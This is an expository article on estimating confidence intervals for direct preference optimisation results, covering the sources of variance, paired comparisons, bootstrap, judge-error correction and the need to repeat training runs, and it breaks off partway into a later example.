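# Confidence intervals for preference optimisation results, and what they cost to estimate

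## What a DPO result is and why it varies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to score highly on it. DPO replaces these two steps with one, and many variants now exist. Researchers compare them by their scores on a test, and a paper usually reports one score per method, from a single training run that produces one model. Shuffling the data differently or choosing other test questions would have produced a different score. A confidence interval estimates the size of this variation, but its width depends on which sources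 of variation it accounts for.

### The DPO loss

Each preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). In one experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, the prompts were Reddit posts and the answers were summaries. Another experiment used 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, each ending in two alternative replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

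Training starts from a model that can already do the task to some degree. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and adjusts the weights of the other copy so as to make the following loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model being trained, which has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages departures from the reference model.

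The quantity $h(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. At the start the two copies are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. It keeps falling as $h$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $h$ for the other.

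The formula assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. RLHF aims for a high reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues worked out which language model would best achieve this aim. For that model, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The difference can therefore be computed from the language models' own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

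*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a DPO result as ordinary logistic prediction, where the input is a prompt with two answers and the output is a guess at which answer people prefer. A DPO model is therefore an estimate fitted to a finite sample, so it has sampling error.

### How a trained model gets its score

Wills and colleagues define a preference accuracy that scores the guesses just described. It is the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with half credit for ties. They do not treat it as a measure of answer quality, because both answers can become less likely even as the preferred one gains relative to the other, and the model may then write something else altogether.

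So researchers mostly score what the model writes. When a question has a checkable answer, the score is accuracy. For example, in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the known one. For open-ended tasks, the score is usually a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their DPO model's summaries with human-written ones, and the model won about 61% of the time. Both scores are averages of marks over prompts, usually marks of 0 or 1, so the same statistics apply.

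### What could have come out differently

The preference pairs are a sample from a larger supply of prompts, answers and annotators. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical setting in which DPO's shortfall from the best possible model has a part proportional to $d/(\beta N)$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $N$ is the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs would halve that part. The sample of pairs is therefore a separate source of variation, although the result is a bound on error and does not measure how much two models trained on different samples would differ.

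DPO results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from scratch, which differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the training data. DPO leaves less to chance because it starts from existing weights, but the seed still sets the order of the pairs. It also sets the starting values of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that many practitioners train while leaving the original ones frozen. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that seeds can have meaningful effects on the final model and advises developers to run several on their best settings. Keeping only the best run suits a developer who wants one strong model, but not somebody comparing two methods, because the best of several runs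 overstates what a method usually gives.

A score can vary even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the hardware or with the number of prompts processed together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) therefore treats the score of a fixed model on a fixed test as a random variable. Rounding also occurs during training, where it can change the model's weights.

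The test prompts are a sample too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as draws from an unseen, unlimited population of questions, because the score is meant to reflect a skill and not performance on a particular list. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, its number right would vary with a standard deviation of 5 across fresh sets of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

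Models usually change their answers between runs, because most systems draw each word at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 developers evaluated 14 models three times each. The typical standard deviation between repeats was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a win-rate test, and 0.22 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Miller advises against removing this randomness by always taking the most likely word, unless that setting is itself being studied. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. Removing the randomness makes each question a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

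Finally, the result depends on the judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a model trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when asked simply which was better, and 54% when the instructions also mentioned conciseness, so the winner depended on the instructions. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time, and agreed with one another on 65% of the judgements. Random inconsistency in a judge averages out over many prompts, but a bias towards long answers does not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction between random error, which shrinks with averaging within a design, and the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method, which shrinks only with averaging over several methods. The intervals below do not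 account for error from a badly chosen judge.

### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Suppose five runs of the same procedure, differing only in their seeds, score 51, 53, 55, 59 and 62 (invented figures). Their mean is 56. Their standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary, is 4.5. More runs would give a better estimate of this spread but would not make it smaller.

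The standard error describes how much the mean of five scores would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with five new seeds. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 4.5/√5 = 2.0, so it shrinks with more runs.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, is to take the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 52.1 to 59.9. With only five scores, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The standard correction uses Student's t distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 2.78 and widens the interval to 50.4 to 61.6.

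The "± 4" in "56 ± 4" might be any of these quantities. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which factors of variability it captures.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. It uses the observed scores in place of the population and draws new samples from them with replacement, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. One draw from the five scores might be 53, 53, 59, 62 and 51, with a mean of 55.6, and another might be 62, 62, 55, 59 and 62, with a mean of 60. After thousands of draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. Five scores have only 3,125 possible draws, so we can list them all, which gives an interval of 52.6 to 59.6. This is much narrower than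 the corrected interval above because five scores are too few to represent a population, and the bootstrap does not correct for that.

The interval also depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling runs captures variation between runs, while resampling a single model's test prompts captures variation from the choice of prompts but not from the seed.

### The variance of an average score

Consider an experiment with $K$ runs on the same preference data, each with its own seed. All $K$ models answer the same $n$ test prompts, and each gives $m$ sampled answers per prompt. The mark for one answer is then an overall mean plus four deviations: this run is better or worse all round, this prompt is easier or harder for every model, this run happens to do well or badly on this prompt, and this answer came out well or badly. If the deviations are independent of one another, their variances (squared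 standard deviations) add, and the variance of the grand average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run-by-prompt}}}{Kn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{Knm}$$

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. The statistical method is old. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) splits up the variance of code-test scores in a similar way, and traces the method to textbook variance-components models and to generalizability theory, which deals with the reliability of measurements.

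Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws behind it. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the run term, and adding runs doesn't reduce the prompt term, since every model faces the same prompts. Dividing the whole variance by the total number of marks, $Knm$, would be wrong because marks that share a run or a prompt are not independent. Sellam and colleagues built a bootstrap that handles this by redrawing runs and test examples separately. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Redrawing both gave a p-value of 0.132, which is weak evidence of a difference. Redrawing only the runs lowered the p-value to 0.005, and redrawing only the examples lowered it to 0.053, so ignoring either source of variation overstated the evidence.

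Now take one run, tested on 500 prompts with one answer each. Let the run-to-run standard deviation be 2 points and the standard deviation of marks between prompts 50 points, which is what marks of 0 or 100 give when the model is right half the time. With one run and one answer per prompt, the last three terms of the formula all have the divisor $n$, so the 50 points can cover them together:

- the run term is 2², or 4;
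- the prompt and answer terms together are 50²/500, or 5;
- the variance is 9, and the standard error is 3 points.

The 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 5.9 points. Counting only the variance from prompts would give plus or minus 4.4. Unlimited prompts would eliminate the prompt variance of 5 but leave the run variance of 4, so the standard error could never fall below 2. Data from a single run can't reveal this floor because they contain no information about how much runs differ.

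Extra answers per prompt help less than extra prompts. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, as in Miller's example, two thirds of the variance of 50² comes from sampling the answers. Four answers per prompt would then halve the variance term of 5 and reduce the standard error from 3 to about 2.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it to 2.4.

The same split shows that scoring each model only once overstates the run-to-run variation. If a laboratory trained many models and scored each once on these 500 prompts, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points rather than 2, even with no run-by-prompt variance, because answer noise adds to the real differences between models.

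### What an interval can be about

Which of the formula's terms belong in a reported interval depends on the quantity the interval is meant to contain, and there are three candidates.

A DPO result may be the score of this trained model over all the prompts it might have been given. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model wants this score. The seed's effect is then part of the score, so the run term drops out, and the standard error in the example is √5, or 2.2 points.

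A DPO result may refer to the average score of this training procedure on this preference data, over all possible seeds. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a single trained artifact from the procedure that made it, and a claim that one loss function beats another is about procedures. All four variance terms count here. The standard error for one run is 3 points, and estimating the variance between runs takes more than one run.

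The result may instead be the procedure's average score when trained on fresh preference data from the same source. This is the widest of the three, and because all $K$ runs used the same pairs, the formula lacks a term it needs, the variance between data samples divided by the number of samples. This term shrinks only when the experimenter draws new pairs and trains on them, not when they run more seeds on the same pairs.

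## The case for an interval around one trained model

A developer who trains with DPO usually releases one set of weights, and every user gets answers from those weights. Other seeds would have produced other models, but nobody will use them. On this view, the quantity worth reporting is how well the released model performs, including any gain or loss from chance in its training.

The data for this interval are also easy to get, because an evaluator can narrow it with more prompts, answers or human labels, without retraining. Many evaluators couldn't retrain the model anyway, because they can use it only through a paid service or have its weights but not the preference pairs. Researchers who study training methods need this interval too. If two models score so closely that a fresh set of prompts could reverse their order, one run of each method gives little reason to prefer either, and allowing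 for run-to-run variation weakens the evidence further.

### The standard error over prompts

Miller calculates the standard error from the marks that a model receives on the $n$ prompts of a test. When every mark is 0 or 1, it depends only on $n$ and the average mark $p$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a DPO model beats a baseline on half of 805 prompts. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/805) = 0.0176, or 1.76 points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts.

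Judges can also declare a tie, which usually counts as half a win. A model that wins 40% of the time, ties 20% and loses 40% still has a win rate of 50%, but its marks vary less, so the interval shrinks to plus or minus 3.1 points. The formula for marks of 0 and 1 would make the interval too wide. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models wrongly used that formula for tests with fractional marks.

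### Prompts that come in groups

Both calculations assume that the test's designers drew each prompt independently, but in many tests they didn't. Reading tests have several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a mathematics test, includes the same problem in many languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

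The remedy, which Miller takes from the social sciences, is a clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each mark, adds up these deviations within each group, and only then squares them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the mark on prompt $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average mark, and $c$ indexes the groups. If the marks within a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the marks within a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation.

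The correction can be large. With Anthropic's models, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test. MGSM's 2,500 questions come from 250 problems, and the larger standard error means they gave only as much precision as about 700 independent questions.

Prompts in win-rate tests can also come in groups. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They sorted the prompts by topic and took two from each of 250 topics. The correction is modest for groups this small. A correlation of 0.2 between scores on two prompts from the same topic would raise the standard error by about 10%.

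### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A win rate means little until someone compares it with another model's. Take two DPO models, A and B, which a judge has compared with the same baseline on the same 805 prompts (invented counts):

| | B beats the baseline | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 320 | 110 | 430 |
| A loses | 75 | 300 | 375 |
| Total | 395 | 410 | 805 |

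Model A wins 53.4% of the time and model B 49.1%, a lead of 4.3 points. If two laboratories had published only these win rates, a reader would have to combine their standard errors as √(1.76² + 1.76²) = 2.49 points. The interval for the lead would then run from −0.5 to 9.2 points, which includes zero.

With the full table, the evaluator can take the difference between the two marks on each prompt, which is +1 on 110 prompts, −1 on 75 and 0 on the other 620. The standard error of the average difference is 1.68 points, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 7.6. The lead is the same, but the interval now excludes zero. Some prompts are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and taking differences removes this shared variation.

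The gain depends on the correlation $r$ between the two models' marks:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

In the example $r$ is 0.54. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. Two models trained from the same starting weights may well have a higher correlation, so comparisons of DPO variants could gain a lot from pairing. Miller asks authors to publish the correlation so that readers can do this calculation.

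His example compares two fictional models that a company might deploy, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a coding test and on MGSM, and Galleon leads by 2.5 on the mathematics test MATH. The paired intervals for Galleon's lead are 1.2 to 3.8 points on MATH, −7.2 to 1.0 on coding and −6.1 to 0.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH interval excludes zero, so the only clear difference favours Galleon, even though Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests. The lead on MATH is smaller but more certain than the lead on coding because MATH has 5,000 questions and the coding test has 164.

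The same quantities show in advance whether a test is large enough. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, the required number of prompts is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the per-prompt differences and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. In the example with models A and B, $v$ is 0.228, so detecting a true lead of 3 points would take about 2,000 prompts. With 805 prompts, the smallest lead that the test would detect 80% of the time is 4.7 points. Miller gets 969 prompts for a 3-point lead, but he assumes marks that can take any value between 0 and 1 and therefore vary less than wins and losses.

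### Bootstrapped win rates

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when a score is a simple average over many prompts, but Arena-Hard scores are more complicated. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers reversed, because judges can favour an answer for its position. This gives 1,000 judgements per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the judgements of all the models together and convert the result into win rates against the older GPT-4. To get a 95% interval, they resample the judgements with replacement 100 times and recompute the win rates each time.

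With only a hundred bootstrap rounds, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, and would shift by roughly a quarter of a standard error if someone repeated the whole bootstrap. More rounds would fix this and take little extra computing time.

The choice of what to redraw matters more. Both judgements on a prompt compare the same two answers, so a bootstrap that redraws the 1,000 judgements one by one treats them as more independent than they are. In the worst case, where the second judgement always repeats the first, a model with a 50% win rate would get an interval of plus or minus 3.1 points instead of the correct 4.4. Redrawing whole prompts, with both of their judgements, avoids this problem.

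Li and colleagues use these intervals to measure how well a test distinguishes between models, which they call separability and define as the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models (190 pairs), separability was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length, and 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older and smaller test. Li and colleagues describe the measure as consistency across random seeds, but these seeds control how judgements are redrawn, not how models are trained.

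Separability is a strict standard. If two models each have a standard error of $s$, their intervals stop overlapping only once the lead exceeds 3.9$s$. The interval for the difference excludes zero once the lead exceeds 2.8$s$ in an unpaired comparison, or 2.0$s$ in a paired one with a correlation of 0.5. Two models can therefore differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. But the 20 models came from many companies and differed widely in quality. Variants of DPO trained from the same starting model would usually score much closer together, so far fewer of those pairs would separate.

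*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals for closely related models. Liu and colleagues added a reward for the quality of a model's reasoning to DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had GPT-4.1 compare the answers of models trained with and without this reward. The score is the share of prompts won minus the share lost. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B as the base model, the model trained with the new reward led by an average of 7.75 points over three tests. Liu and colleagues pooled the 480 test prompts, resampled them 10,000 times, and got an interval of −1.46 to 14.61, which includes zero.

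The ordinary standard error gives nearly the same answer. The published percentages imply 216 wins, 78 ties and 186 losses, a lead of 6.25 points with an interval of −1.9 to 14.4. This lead and its interval are for the average over all 480 prompts. The headline lead of 7.75 points is larger because it gives each test equal weight, although one has 80 prompts and the others 200 each.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other base models. Three of those intervals exclude zero, with lower ends of only 0.21, 0.62 and 1.88 points, and the fourth includes it, with a lower end of −0.63. All five leads are positive, which is stronger evidence than any one interval, but the five results are not independent because they all used the same prompts and judge. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the power formula shows that detecting a true lead of 6.25 points 80% of the time would take about 1,700 prompts.

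### Small test sets

The figure of 1.96 standard errors comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks follows a nearly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approximation for tests with thousands of examples but object to it for tests with fewer than a few hundred, where they find that it usually makes error bars much too small. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods, which they say are just as practical.

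If a model solves 38 of 40 test problems, the usual formula gives an interval of 88.2% to 101.8%, which includes impossible scores above 100%. If it solves all 40, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. A bootstrap interval also has zero width in that case, because every sample redrawn from 40 correct answers contains only correct answers.

A well-known frequentist fix adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the formula. For 38 out of 40, this gives an interval of 82.4% to 99.4%. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, the middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 83.5% to 98.5%. For 40 out of 40, the frequentist fix gives 89.3% to 101.6%, which the evaluator has to cut off at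 100%, while the Bayesian interval runs from 91.4% to 99.9%.

The objection matters less for the win rates in most DPO papers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have at least 500 prompts, and win rates are often near 50%, where the normal approximation works best. Even with 20 successes out of 40, the usual formula gives plus or minus 15.5 points and the corrected one gives 14.8. The usual formula is less reliable for small mathematics tests, scores near 0% or 100%, and large tests with only a few independent groups.

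### Variation between answers

The standard error over prompts includes the randomness of sampled answers, because that randomness adds to the variation in marks across prompts. An evaluator can reduce its contribution by sampling several answers per prompt, averaging their marks, and computing the standard error from those averages.

In Miller's example, the chances of success on different questions are evenly spread, and sampling answers causes two thirds of the variance. Sampling two answers per question instead of one removes a third of the total variance, and sampling six removes five ninths. On a test with 198 such questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 13 points to 7.5. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the evaluator can use the model's probability for the correct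 option as the score, which eliminates the noise from sampling answers. This doesn't work for open-ended answers, on which most DPO comparisons depend.

Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 developers evaluated each of 14 models three times, with a typical standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval. Three evaluations are too few to estimate one model's standard deviation well, but the typical value across 14 models is much more reliable. Li and colleagues list AlpacaEval at 800 prompts, so a model with a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points on one evaluation. Answer noise of 1.24 points would account for about half of the corresponding variance. Averaging three evaluations would lower the standard error to about 1.4 points, and unlimited evaluations to about 1.3. For two models with one evaluation each, answer noise alone gives their difference a standard deviation of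 1.75 points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could disappear when somebody evaluates the same two models again.

Error bars from repeated evaluations of one trained model are easy to mistake for a measure of variation between training runs. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) proposed RePO, a variant of DPO, and compared it with DPO and other methods on mathematics problems. They report means, standard deviations and 95% intervals over five random seeds. The seeds controlled decoding, in which a trained model samples the words of its answer, so each model answered the same problems five times. The intervals therefore don't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

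The reported intervals also leave out the choice of problems. The DPO version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored 76.1% on GSM8K, with a reported interval of plus or minus 1.1 points. This is a reasonable interval for the model's long-run average on those 1,319 problems. An interval for its accuracy on problems of that kind in general must also include variation between problems, which widens it to about plus or minus 1.7 points. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the same model averaged 25%, with a reported interval of plus or minus 4.9 points. Allowing for other problems would widen that to about 11.5 points. RePO's 8-point lead over DPO on AMC23 amounts to about three problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that their comparisons are robust to sampling variability, which holds for the sampling of answers.

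### Errors of the judge

Every method so far treats the judge's marks as correct. If the judge systematically favours one kind of answer, every bootstrap sample contains the same bias, so the bootstrap gives a narrow interval around the wrong number, and adding prompts only narrows it further.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. They describe a judge by two rates. For win rates, the sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that the judge picks the model's answer when people prefer it, and the specificity $q_0$ is the probability that the judge picks the other answer when people prefer that one. If people prefer the model's answer at a true rate $\theta$, the judge will on average report a win rate of

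$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true win rate of 50% is reported as 60%, while a true rate of 90% is reported as 84%. The reported rate is correct only when the true rate is 75%, because the judge's two kinds of error then cancel out.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

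The hats mark estimates. To estimate the two rates, people label a calibration set, a smaller collection of comparisons that the judge also marks. These estimates are uncertain too, so the variance of the corrected win rate has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{SE}_p^2 + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\text{SE}_0^2 + \hat\theta^2\,\text{SE}_1^2}{D^2}$$

Here $D$ is the denominator of the corrected win rate, and $\text{SE}_p$, $\text{SE}_0$ and $\text{SE}_1$ are the standard errors of $\hat p$, $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$. The earlier formula for marks of 0 and 1 gives each standard error. For $\hat q_1$, the number of marks is the number of calibration comparisons in which people preferred the model's answer, and for $\hat q_0$ it is the number in which they preferred the other answer.

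Suppose a judge gives a DPO model a 60% win rate on 805 prompts. In the calibration set, the judge agreed with people 90 of the 100 times they preferred the model's answer, and 70 of the 100 times they preferred the other answer.

- The corrected win rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%.
- The three parts of the numerator are 0.00030, 0.00053 and 0.00023, which sum to about 0.00105.
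- Dividing by 0.60² gives a variance of 0.0029, so the standard error is 5.4 points.

The 95% interval runs from 39.4% to 60.6%. Lee and colleagues also add imaginary successes and failures to each estimate, as in the repair for small tests, and shift the centre slightly, giving an interval of 39.0% to 60.6%. Without correction, the interval would have been 56.6% to 63.4%, and the model would have appeared to beat the baseline clearly. More than 70% of the numerator comes from the calibration set, so more human labels would narrow the interval faster than more prompts would.

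Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with the same two rates, 1,000 test examples and 200 calibration examples. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and the uncorrected ones almost never did, except near the point where the errors balance. They also tested it on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95 to 99% of repeated trials. But these intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is far too wide to distinguish most variants of DPO.

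With labels this scarce, an evaluator might do better to compute the win rate from the human labels alone. According to the formulas, if the true win rate is 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge is the better choice only when it agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. The correction also assumes that each comparison has one correct human verdict, which is doubtful for some tasks. In the summary experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with one another on only 65% of judgements.

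A comparison between two models can keep the right sign despite judge error. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. In the example, a true lead of 10 points would be reported as 6. The rates may differ, though, when one training method produces longer answers and the judge tends to rate longer answers higher. Suppose that two models both have a true win rate of 50%, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 for the one that writes more. That model's reported win rate becomes 65% against the other's 60%, a lead of 5 points that comes entirely from judge error. Correcting each model with its own calibration set would remove this lead, but would require twice as many human labels.

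### What the intervals leave out

These intervals all apply to prompts like those in the test. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from the prompts that demanded the most skill, so its intervals describe performance on difficult, mostly technical requests. A company whose users mainly want help with letters would learn less from such an interval than its width suggests, because no formula for the standard error can account for the difference in prompts.

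The intervals also assume that the evaluator chose the model before seeing its score. Developers often train several candidates and release the one that does best on the test. Suppose that ten candidates each have a true win rate of 50% and are tested on the same 805 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks. The best candidate's score will on average be about 1.9 points too high, and so will the centre of the interval around it. Scoring the chosen model on fresh prompts removes this bias without any retraining.

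Finally, the intervals leave out variation between training runs, which matters because most DPO papers compare methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains in their experiments to the reward they added, which is a claim about a method, but their intervals can support only claims about particular pairs of trained models. Even if two methods are equally good on average, one run of each will produce two different models, and with enough prompts the paired interval will almost certainly exclude zero.

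## The case for repeating the training run

A paper that introduces a variant of DPO usually recommends it to people who will train their own models rather than use the paper's weights. These readers need to know how well the method does on average and how much a single run can differ from that average. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats a method's performance as a random variable and each training run as one draw from it. On this view, a paper that trains one model per method has a sample size of one for each, even if it tests the models on thousands of prompts.

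Agricultural trials face the same problem. Suppose a farmer spreads one fertiliser on one field and a second on another, then weighs a thousand plants from each. The farmer can establish that plants grew larger in one field, but the fields may also differ in soil and drainage. The farmer would need more fields, not more plants, to separate those effects from the fertiliser's. In a comparison of training methods, each run corresponds to a field and each test prompt to a plant. Statisticians use the word pseudoreplication for counting the plants as if they were fields.

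Extra prompts make this mistake more likely. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, and a researcher compares one run of each using the paired interval over prompts. If the marks vary as in the earlier example with models A and B, the interval will exclude zero in about 32% of experiments with 805 prompts, 65% with 5,000 and 92% with 100,000.

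### Early evidence

The concern became prominent in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and used a t-test to compare the groups' results, averaged over the whole course of training. The p-value was 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that two algorithms differ.

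There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a sound test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about six of them. The experiment therefore shows how far apart two averages of five runs can be, but not how often they are that far apart. Henderson and colleagues also compared two algorithms on a simulated walking task, with five runs each. One scored 44% higher on average, but the bootstrap interval for this lead ran from −81% to 112%. Many papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, or reported only the best few.

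Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found large seed effects in language models too. They fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, varying two random seeds. One seed set the starting values of a small final layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's weights, and the other set the order of the training data. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, with 2,500 training examples. It was 0.28 points on SST, a test of whether film reviews are positive, with 67,000 training examples. Some runs on the smaller datasets failed to learn anything useful, which accounts for part of the spread.

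The best of 625 BERT runs on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, scored 91.4. The published score of XLNet, a newer model, was 89.2, and earlier papers had put BERT at 88.0 and 90.7. Which model ranked higher could therefore depend on which BERT run an author reported. These figures show that results can vary a great deal between runs even when nearly all the starting weights are the same. They don't show how large seed effects are in DPO, which usually has more training data than RTE and may not add a new layer.

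### Significant results that change sign

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) is a recent example of what goes wrong when significance within one run is treated as evidence about a method. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to follow a group conversation, write out its reasoning, and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. They used reinforcement learning with two different rewards. One depended only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the written reasoning.

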